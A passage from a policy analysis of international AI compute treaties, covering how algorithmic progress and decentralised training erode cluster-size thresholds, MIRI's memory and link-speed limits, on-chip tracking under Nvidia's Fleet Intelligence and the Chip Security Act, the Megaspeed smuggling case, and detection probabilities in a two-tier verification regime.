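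### Better algorithms shrink the line

Scher and colleagues take their rate of progress from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the FLOP needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. To keep the same assurance about what people can train outside declared sites, governments would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster just as fast. If efficiency improves by a factor $r$ each year, then after $t$ years

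$$\text{line} = \frac{\text{starting line}}{r^t}$$

If the line had to fall threefold a year to keep up with better training methods, a line of 10,000 H100-equivalents would drop to about 3,300 after one year, 370 after three and 41 after five. By then it would cover shared research machines such as Delta and Jean Zay, which were far below the original line.

The parties could instead leave the line at 10,000. A cluster of that size now needs about 19 months to reach $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the scale of the largest runs of 2025. After three years, it could train an equally capable model in about three weeks, and after five years in two and a half days. Those runs would need so few operations that they would stay well within a cap of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so the parties would have to lower the cap as well as the line.

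Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), relying on a 2024 study, puts the improvement at two- to sixfold a year. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured how much more capable models became each year at a fixed training budget, and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its ability scale, with a median of about 0.4. It also notes that carelessly comparing individual models could produce an apparent improvement of $5^{12}$ (about 244 million) times a year.

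The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to a line that starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents:

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until the line reaches one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5,000 | 1,250 | 313 | 13 years |
| 3× | 3,333 | 370 | 41 | 8 years |
| 6× | 1,667 | 46 | 1 | 5 years |
| 60× | 167 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | 2 years |

A treaty might itself slow the decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to the roughly fourfold annual growth in training budgets, and less of it to a steady flow of new ideas. Its extrapolations suggest that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose gains depend on scale: the switch to transformers (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data.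 If this is right, a cap that stopped budgets from growing would also slow the improvement in algorithms. Relying on this would be risky because the evidence stops in 2023, before developers began to get large gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and from letting models reason for longer.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the necessary FLOP by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery would require the parties to lower a line of 10,000 to about 1,400 at once. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps than about steady progress, which would give governments warning that the agreement was becoming unstable.

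### Slowing the research instead

If a line of 16 chips fell threefold a year, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The draft would restrict research that greatly reduces the computing power needed for advanced general-purpose AI. A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled (allowed under monitoring) or prohibited. Developers training a model with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in the code, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

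Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, which makes interviews and whistleblower programmes seem practical. Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. But he thinks the restrictions could fail if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if a government kept inspectors out of a classified programme. Tracking human researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems learned to do the research.

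A looser agreement might not restrict research, particularly if its only purpose were to make developers test their largest models. Its parties should then expect to lower the line nearly every year and to inspect more small owners each time.

### Training on scattered chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and low-communication training allows those chips to be farther apart. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and the groups combine their corrections to the model after every step. For a large model, this means sending an enormous amount of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that ordinary training of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, would take about 5,000 years over typical home internet connections.

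Low-communication methods let each group of chips take many training steps alone before it combines its corrections with those of the other groups. Researchers have run groups alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cuts traffic between groups by a factor of 500.

The loss grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect as dividing computing power by 1.5. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 groups and estimates that they would need about six times as many FLOP as a single site to produce an equally good model. Extrapolating that far from eight groups is rough. Even if the estimate holds, the penalty would protect a fixed line only briefly, since algorithms that improve threefold a year would cancel it out in about 20 months.

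The largest training runs over the internet have used between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about a thousand times less than the largest conventional runs. Their compute has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while that of the largest conventional runs has grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that decentralized training will match the largest training runs this decade. The techniques can probably be scaled up, but the people who run decentralized networks would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could manage $3 \times 10^{27}$. From these comparisons,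 Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

These figures are more reassuring for a loose cap than for a strict one. A run the size of Folding@home would reach only 4% of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but it would be 20 times MIRI's cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025 could already pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 13 days. Such networks recruit volunteers openly, so governments could easily find them. An organisation that secretly owned all the scattered chips would be much harder to find.

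### Does this defeat compute governance?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for a run that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for a run in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

Distributed training makes it easier to split a run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest job. The companies could detect this if they shared and compared information about their customers' network traffic. Decentralised training makes a run hard to stop. If nobody coordinates the run, a government has no operator it can order to shut it down, and the remaining computers can carry on when some drop out. No training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, though some developers were aiming for this.

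Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think such fears are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier model, even counting chips spread across several sites. A government could track those companies' purchases wherever they put the chips, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts from them. Anyone secretly building many small sites would also have to connect them with fibre-optic cables, which would take conspicuous construction work.

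Kryś and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the biggest companies to stay ahead because low-communication methods change where developers can use chips without reducing how many they need. They also think export controls will remain useful.

Heim and Pilz make a good case about companies near the frontier, but it is weaker for a treaty like MIRI's. A government could buy chips through front companies or from its own chipmakers, and a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP requires far fewer chips than a frontier model does. The argument about cables also weakens as training methods need less communication.

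Reinforcement learning requires chips to exchange updates less often, because most of the work is running the model and scoring its answers. According to the publication Transformer, a shift toward it could remove some of the features that make training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning was poorly understood. Epoch AI has since reported that a start-up did one such run over the internet with more than 800 machines.

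### A memory limit for small clusters

MIRI's first draft already prohibited unregistered clusters from training a model together, but that ban would be useful only if somebody could enforce it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that, under the original size rule, a determined evader could have spread a forbidden run over many small, unregistered clusters.

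MIRI responded by adding memory to the rule. A cluster now counts if it has more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total.

Memory matters because a group of chips that trains alone normally has to hold its own working copy of the model, and chips with the same speed can have very different amounts of memory. Nvidia's H200 computes about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80. The old rule would have allowed a set of sixteen H200s to go unregistered, but the new one allows at most nine.

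MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. For each extra site, the evader must disguise another purchase and send technicians to another place. The rule also burdens honest owners, since a laboratory with ten H200s would now have to register them and move them into a declared site.

MIRI also relies on measures already in the draft: the initial search for existing chips, whistleblower protections, and challenge inspections. It thinks that so many sites would need enough technicians that somebody would probably talk, and that evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others.

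*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends tracking the chips and using forensic accounting, which means searching financial records for the purchases.

MIRI thinks an evader is highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret from all of these. That is convincing for a private company, but a government could staff the sites with soldiers, keep the purchases out of commercial records and, under the draft's voting rule, veto a challenge inspection. Against a government, the initial search would matter most, because it would be difficult to hide chips in small sites once inspectors had counted them.

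If a two-tier regime drew its line at 1,000 H100-equivalents, the matching memory limit would be 80,000 gigabytes. That is enough for any current model, so the limit would do little to restrict what one cluster could train. The memory rule is useful mainly when the line is low.

### Link speeds as a sign of training

Slow links between chips would let a declared site run models but not train them. Copies of a finished model can answer users without exchanging data, but copies in training have to combine their updates.

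In its July 2026 study of link limits, MIRI estimates how much traffic DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would generate in training and in answering users. The corrections from one training step come to about 1.3 terabytes, and each group of chips must both send and receive that much. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips that only answers users might produce 720,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second. At two bytes each, that is about 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training traffic.

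The experiment used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, and the gap was about the same size. The servers exchanged around one gigabyte per second during training and about ten kilobytes per second while running a language model. Among permitted tasks, generating images produced the most traffic, peaking at around 700 kilobytes per second. The researchers suggest a limit of one megabyte per second for a setup like theirs.

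At that speed, a group would need more than 15 days to send one full set of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Low-communication training would not solve this, because a group that worked alone for 500 ten-second steps would compute for 83 minutes and then wait 15 days. The researchers also tested whether a small low-communication job could evade their monitor. The job cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still far above the limit.

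Engineers could install the prototype in a few weeks, and it would not reveal users' questions or the model's answers. But it could not yet support a treaty, because the software runs on the owner's machines and the owner could falsify its reports. A treaty would need hardware that inspectors trust, or limits built into the cables and switches. Results from four chips are also weak evidence of how the prototype would work at a site with 100,000.

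Two weaknesses would remain even with secure equipment. A limit between groups cannot stop training within a group, so each group would have to be too small to exceed the cap alone. The method also works best for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which developers adjust all of a model's parameters. It works less well for reinforcement learning, which looks more like ordinary use, and for training that adjusts only a small part of a model, which produces less traffic. MIRI's researchers leave both cases for later work, but the cases matter because the draft's limit on further training of existing models is a tenth of its limit on training new ones.

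Link limits could still make a falling line easier for some owners to comply with. Suppose the line dropped from 1,000 chips to 300, and a company with 800 chips used them only to run models for customers. Inspectors could divide its cluster into groups of 16 with slow links between them, seal the equipment and return occasionally. The company could then keep its chips and continue serving its customers. This would not help a university that trained its own models, because the limits would prevent that training.

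### Who may move the line, and how quickly

A treaty would soon be out of date if every change required ratification. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body propose new values for the FLOP thresholds and the cluster size. In an emergency, its Director-General could change these values or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

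Steady progress would not require such speed. If training methods improve threefold a year, the line should fall by only about 9% in 30 days. The emergency power would help more after a jump like the transformer, when the council might need time to understand what had happened.

The council is a bigger obstacle, because either the United States or China could let an emergency change lapse. Either could also veto the technical body's decision, which could end the change sooner. A government might be tempted to use its veto if its own companies and universities would come under inspection. Thirty days is a quarter of the time the draft allows governments to register and consolidate clusters at the start, so some owners might wait to see whether the change survived before moving any chips.

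The treaty might lower the line by a fixed factor each year unless both governments agreed to leave it alone, so that a deadlock would tighten the rules instead of loosening them. Owners would know years ahead when their clusters would come under inspection. If training methods improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, inspectors would visit some owners unnecessarily, and either government could block a correction.

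The parties would also need evidence of how fast training methods were improving, which under MIRI's draft would come from the supervised runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. If new models at a given size became more capable, the technical body could lower the thresholds. It would learn less about secret research, because an undisclosed discovery would not show up until somebody used it in a supervised run.

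Because of these delays, the line should start lower than today's methods require. With one review a year and threefold progress between reviews, a line that today's methods would put at 30,000 should start at about 10,000, because that is where it will need to be by the next review. If the line must also allow for a jump as large as the transformer, starting at 10,000 would be low enough only if today's methods justified about 216,000. Few negotiators would accept a margin that large, but a smaller one would depend on the emergency power working.

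Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a better method. He also thinks governments may recognise only afterwards that a threshold has become too high. This is a reason to lower the threshold often and by small amounts rather than wait for proof that it has failed.

The register of dispersed chips would make it easier to lower the line. If a two-tier regime lowered its line from 1,000 chips to 300, the register would already list the owners with between 300 and 1,000 chips, so their first inspections could be scheduled. MIRI's plan doesn't require a register of holdings below its line, so lowering its threshold from 16 chips to eight would first require another search for holdings. The two-tier regime would still need enough inspectors for the new sites, whose number could grow quickly as the line fell.

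## How far tracking of dispersed chips can be relied on

A register of small owners helps governments lower the threshold only while its entries stay accurate. An owner can report 300 chips honestly in January and sell half of them in March. Whether anyone notices depends on how many chips can respond to a check, what the law requires of their owners, how hard it is to fake a response, and how much the verifier can learn from a genuine one.

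### Which chips can answer

Nvidia already offers its customers something close to the tracking system that a lower tier would need. The product, Fleet Intelligence, was designed to help data centre operators find chips that are overheating, failing or sitting idle. The owner installs a small program on each server. The program reads the chips' power use, temperature, faults and connections and sends the readings to a free cloud service that Nvidia runs. On newer chips it also collects signed measurements of the firmware, which Nvidia compares with its own reference values every day.

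On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for some "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The tool would show which chips these companies have, and where, when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

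Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and no exact method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia also disclosed no penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Those companies might lose business, however. A few weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

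Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. A single supercomputer that Nvidia is building with Oracle for the US Department of Energy will contain 100,000 chips. Coverage should rise as neoclouds install the tool, but the new duty does not apply to American companies, or to foreign universities and firms that run chips for their own use. These owners would make up most of a lower tier.

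Tracking is also less reliable for older chips. Fleet Intelligence can attest Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it can't attest them, so a verifier would have to trust what the owner's server reports. Software could probably close this gap, since the H100 has a signing key that other Nvidia services use. An Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025 that the company was exploring ways to support older models, according to TRT World.

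Chips from other makers are the biggest gap for a treaty with China. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 4 December) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling even the H200s that Washington licensed for China. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman, says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of the year, but gives no source. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. None of Huawei's chips would appear in Nvidia's service or sales records. A two-tier treaty would need Huawei to build an equivalent service that American inspectors were willing to trust.

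### What the Chip Security Act would add

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted, but the bill doesn't require location checks as such.

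That term covers more than location checks by signal. A House Rules Committee draft from July 2025 also lists periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's site, and certificates from an American company that keeps secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department would choose among such options, so an exporter might comply without having its chips' locations checked by signal. This flexibility accommodates data centres that have no outside network connection.

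Under the March text, Commerce would also have to write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. The rule would cover evidence of tampering and allow reasonable time for repairs. A treaty's lower tier would need almost the same rule for missed check-ins, so a few years of American experience with false alarms would help the treaty's designers.

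Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it found any appropriate, up to two more years to require them. If Congress enacted that text this month, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and the stronger ones might not arrive until about December 2030. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms and one year for the assessment. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, suspects industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

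Rehman makes two other criticisms that matter for treaties. First, "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. Second, the bill would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would be the natural starting point for a treaty register.

The Chip Security Act would let officials learn that a chip had gone missing but give them no way to turn it off. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, overstates slightly when it says that the bill explicitly prohibits kill switches. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area), so a chipmaker could still add either by choice. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors,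 plans a tougher bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae.

The Act is close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching it to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that he was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. Her sources said the text had changed very little, but the final version was not yet public. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

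Even then, the Act would apply only to exports, so under a treaty it would help the United States track chips in countries such as Malaysia but would not help China track chips in the United States. Reports of failed checks would also go to the US Commerce Department. For a foreign verifier to use the system, Congress would have to extend it to domestic owners and let another country see the results, and both changes would be unpopular.

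### Cost and feasibility

Signal-based checks are probably the right choice for small owners. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that they were the cheapest option, according to MIT Technology Review as relayed by Infobae. The magazine also considered them the hardest to evade. Audits cost about the same per visit whether a building holds 20 chips or 2,000, which makes them a poor fit for a tier of small holdings.

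The chip industry spent much of the past two years disputing that such checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia's decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers makes it hard to argue that checks are infeasible, at least the kind that export control needs.

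A better objection, from the Townhall piece, is that buyers who dislike tracked chips may turn to Huawei, which would shrink the tracked share of the world's chips. In a similar case, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. The risk is serious for a rule that one country imposes alone. A treaty that bound both American and Chinese chipmakers would leave buyers with fewer untracked alternatives, so tracking might work better under an agreement than before one.

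### Whether the answer is genuine

An owner with physical access to a chip may be able to defeat the protection on its key, because Nvidia did not design that protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. This weakness may be acceptable for catching smugglers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, which would need much more research. It argues that the checks would still deter large projects, whose owners would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. The deterrent is weaker for someone hiding only 60 chips, who has far fewer locations to fake.

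Governments have more time and better laboratories than smugglers. The 2024 estimates put secure mechanisms between 18 months and 4 years away, but Ansari's 2026 survey still classed attestation that can withstand governments as needing research and development. This is only weak evidence against the estimates, because they count from when firms begin the work, and before 2026 few customers or governments gave firms a reason to begin. Even so, a treaty drafted in 2027 could enter into force before the secure version is ready.

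The fingerprinting proposal from Tee and Happel would identify a chip by its manufacturing differences, so there would be no key for an owner to steal. The maker would record each chip's patterns before sale. Each pattern depends on a random number, called a seed. A verifier could use each seed only once, because an owner could replay the old answer if the seed were reused.

The maker has to record enough patterns for the chip's whole working life. Weekly checks for five years would use 260 seeds. At Tee and Happel's rate of eight runs per seed and about 2.9 seconds per run, recording them would take about an hour and 40 minutes per chip. A factory could probably manage that. For the millions of chips already sold, somebody would have to visit each one and confirm its identity before recording anything, so governments would still have to find the chips first.

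The tests so far are very small, using 24 chips rented through an online marketplace. Every result was correct, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends down to 98.5%. If the true accuracy were 98.5%, checking 100,000 dispersed chips every week would produce 1,500 wrong results each time, and a verifier could not rely on a mismatch as evidence. Telling a million chips apart would also take more recorded patterns than telling 24 apart.

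Nobody has yet shown that a chip's pattern stays the same after three weeks in a shipping container, in a hotter room, or after years of use. Nor has anyone tried hard to imitate a chip's pattern without having the chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing several different tests and holding some back, so that an owner who had beaten all the known tests could never be sure of beating the next one. That seems sensible, and would help even if no single test were secure.

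### What a location check cannot show

Avellar and Grunewald distinguish checking where a chip is from checking who uses it and for what. Even if the security problems were solved and every response were genuine, a signal would show only the chip's approximate location. CAIS Action Fund gives the accuracy as about 50 miles. A circle with that radius covers some 20,000 square kilometres, about the area of Slovenia.

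Whether chips should be inspected as a large cluster or tracked as dispersed depends on whether they are working together, which location checks can't show. Suppose 40 owners around one city each have 250 registered H100s, below an inspection threshold of 1,000, and all 10,000 chips answer every check from the right region. The replies would be the same whether the chips belonged to 40 unrelated laboratories or one organisation controlled them all in buildings joined by private fibre, which would let it break a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 28 hours.

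Location checks can rule out some clusters, since a chip near Madrid and a chip near Oslo can't be in the same data hall. This was useful when training required all the chips to be in one place, but low-communication training is making it less useful each year. Location checks alone therefore can't enforce a cluster-size threshold.

Fleet Intelligence already collects other data that could help, such as readings on the links between chips, network traffic and how heavily each chip is used. If 40 sites started and stopped work at the same moments for a month, a verifier would have reason to investigate. But Nvidia describes signatures only for the firmware measurements. The other readings come from a program on the owner's server, so an owner who wanted to mislead the verifier could presumably alter them.

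Collecting more revealing data would also deprive supporters of their best political argument, that the Act would check where chips are and never what they compute. CAIS Action Fund makes this point to reassure owners, and it is right that a location signal is much less intrusive than the power readings that data centres already collect, which can give clues about when a company is training a model. Verifiers looking for hidden clusters under a treaty would want the data that the Act's supporters promise not to collect.

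Rented chips raise a similar difficulty. A developer can use them remotely, and they would pass every location check because they never move. In his opening statement at the hearing on 3 December, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Commerce Department handles this with a separate rule on remote access, in force since 19 November. An amendment proposed in the House in June would have officials look for chip mechanisms that can detect illegal access as well as diversion (House Rules Committee, 2026). Under a treaty, a developer could rent 900 chips from each of 20 small clouds, all below the inspection threshold, and only the rental contracts would connect them.

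### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, Transformer reported. By December 2026 he had given up that position, telling the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, somewhere down the line from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

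The number of chips smuggled is uncertain. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. If that is right, smugglers moved more chips in one year than Fleet Intelligence now covers. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, partly through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. In October, Nvidia still called the known diversion insignificant.

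Smuggling is known to happen, but the allegation that prompted the hearing is unproven. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, sent Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still looking.

Huang's account of the inspections is more useful for judging tracking, whether or not Megaspeed is guilty. Nvidia tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, and Megaspeed blocked some of the attempts. The chips arrived inside computers that often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months. Huang said Nvidia began to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box examined. Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list.

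Nvidia did not learn what was in the boxes by refusing further sales, and the refusal may not have stopped the supply either. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays Bloomberg's reporting that Nvidia says it ended all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, that November. Both could be true if Megaspeed bought from another of Nvidia's customers. Bloomberg also reported that the Megaspeed sales Nvidia disclosed to the US government fell about 50,000 chips short. This is a press report, not an official finding.

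GB300s belong to the Blackwell generation, so they can attest, but not while they are boxed and without power. Even if the 17,544 processors were no faster than H100s, together they could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 16 hours, too quickly for any schedule of check-ins to catch them. A treaty would put a shipment that size in the upper tier, with inspectors present when it arrived. The lower tier has the same problem on a smaller scale. Three hundred H100s would need about 39 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, so an owner who could plausibly leave them boxed for two months would have time to do it somewhere else.

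The obvious fix is to count a chip as missing from the day it leaves the seller until it first responds to a location check, and to set a short deadline for unpacking. Some honest buyers would miss the deadline because their buildings weren't ready, so inspectors would need the right to visit and open the crates. Nvidia, as a seller, relied on its customer's goodwill and could only threaten to stop selling to it.

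Megaspeed is evidence about tracking without assured access. It does not show that on-chip tracking fails, because Nvidia had not required anyone to use it when these shipments went out. Nvidia had a strong reason to protect its reputation, but it could not get a full count of its own products at a customer's site. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership with the US government. Such a partnership could help with a firm in Singapore. If the owner were another government, inspectors would need a treaty right to enter, and that government would have to honour it.

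### Whose servers and whose keys

The Chinese government is already suspicious of American tracking. In 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as back doors, hidden ways for the United States to get into secure systems. Nvidia denied it, and its chief security officer argued that August that building back doors and kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

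The evidence favours Nvidia on the narrow point, since a location check measures a delay and cannot switch a chip off, and anyone can read the source code of the program that Fleet Intelligence installs. But the chips' inner workings are proprietary, so reading that code can't rule out hidden functions in the chips. Foster's plan to make chips verify a licence before connecting would also give a Chinese regulator new reasons for suspicion, because it would build on the same ability of a chip to prove its identity to an American server.

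Servers are the easier part to share. Each government could run its own, because a timing check depends only on the verifier's clock, the verifier's location and the chip's public key. But a server must be near a chip to locate it precisely. Chengdu is about 1,100 km from Hanoi, so an American server in Hanoi could at best place a chip in Chengdu within a circle that also includes Guangzhou. To do better, the United States would need servers inside China, and China would want them inside the United States. Both demands would be small compared with the inspections that the upper tier involves.

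Keys are harder to share. Under Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chips, issues the certificates, publishes the reference values, runs the service that compares them and reports the result. An American auditor can accept that, but a Chinese verifier would have to trust a company subject to American law to say which American chips exist. If Nvidia kept copies of some keys, a server anywhere could impersonate chips that had gone to a secret site. If it left a batch of chips out of its records, nobody would know to query them. The United States would have the same worries about Huawei.

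*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that no single technique can make hardware trustworthy. It proposes several layers of protection, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral third parties, even between geopolitical rivals. These two governments are unlikely to accept neutral verifiers, since even under MIRI's draft each would run its own verification. It would be more plausible to use the inspectors that the draft already stations in chip factories. They could watch the makers install the keys, or have each chip carry two keys, one from each side, so that a forger would need both.

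Either arrangement could work for chips made after the treaty begins. But Nvidia put the keys into today's H100s long before any negotiations, and a Chinese inspector arriving now could not check whether copies of them exist.

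## Whether the combination is stronger or weaker than its parts

A two-tier regime would use such keys to track its small clusters and inspectors to watch its large ones. Good inspections at large sites do nothing to stop a run on small clusters if a developer can choose where to cheat. But when one run has to get past the checks in both tiers, even two mediocre checks can give a good chance of detection.

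### When the violator can choose

Baker and colleagues' weakest-link rule covers a violator who has a choice. If $d_1$, $d_2$ and so on are the chances of detection on each available route, a well-informed violator takes the lowest:

$$P(\text{detection}) = \min(d_1, d_2, \ldots)$$

Nobody has measured these detection rates for AI chips, so the table below uses invented ones. In this example, inspectors detect 95% of forbidden runs at declared sites, tracking detects 40% of forbidden runs on the chips it covers, and the search for unregistered chips finds half of all hidden clusters.

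| Where the forbidden run takes place | Inspected sites for nearly all chips | On-chip controls alone | Two-tier regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large registered cluster | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Small registered cluster | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Chips nobody registered | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Violator's best route** | **50%** | **40%** | **40%** |

With these numbers, the two-tier regime does no better than on-chip controls alone, even though it has inspectors at every large site. Keeping nearly all chips at inspected sites does only a little better, because a violator can still use a hidden cluster.

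If tracking detected 60% of violations instead of 40%, all three regimes would score 50%. So the tracking tier doesn't have to match the inspectors, and it weakens the regime only if it is worse than the search for hidden chips, which may be poor. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known facilities, controlling new chips and finding hidden ones, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

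The weakest-link rule treats every route as equally useful to the violator, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. In the hypothetical country with 50,000 dispersed chips, all the chips together would need about 116 days to reach $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. To finish within a year, a violator would need about 16,000 chips, spread over at least 16 clusters if the inspection threshold were 1,000 chips. A violator might prefer to risk cheating at a declared site rather than organize a conspiracy that large. Under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, one cluster just below the threshold could reach the cap in 12 days, so the weakest-link rule applies almost in full.

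### When the violator has to pass both checks

Some violations would have to get past more than one check. Suppose someone takes 1,000 chips from small registered owners and connects them in a warehouse. The chips miss their check-ins, which exposes the scheme 40% of the time, and the search for hidden clusters finds the warehouse half the time. If the two checks fail independently, the chance of detection is

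$$1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2) = 1-(0.6 \times 0.5) = 70\%$$

This is better than either check alone. But the gain disappears if both checks fail for the same reason. If $s$ is the chance of a shared failure that defeats both, the result becomes

$$P(\text{detection}) = (1-s)\,[1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2)]$$

A 20% chance of shared failure lowers the chance of detection from 70% to 56%, and a 50% chance lowers it to 35%. Adding more checks with the same weakness would help less and less, because the chance of detection can never exceed $1-s$, where $s$ is the chance of shared failure.

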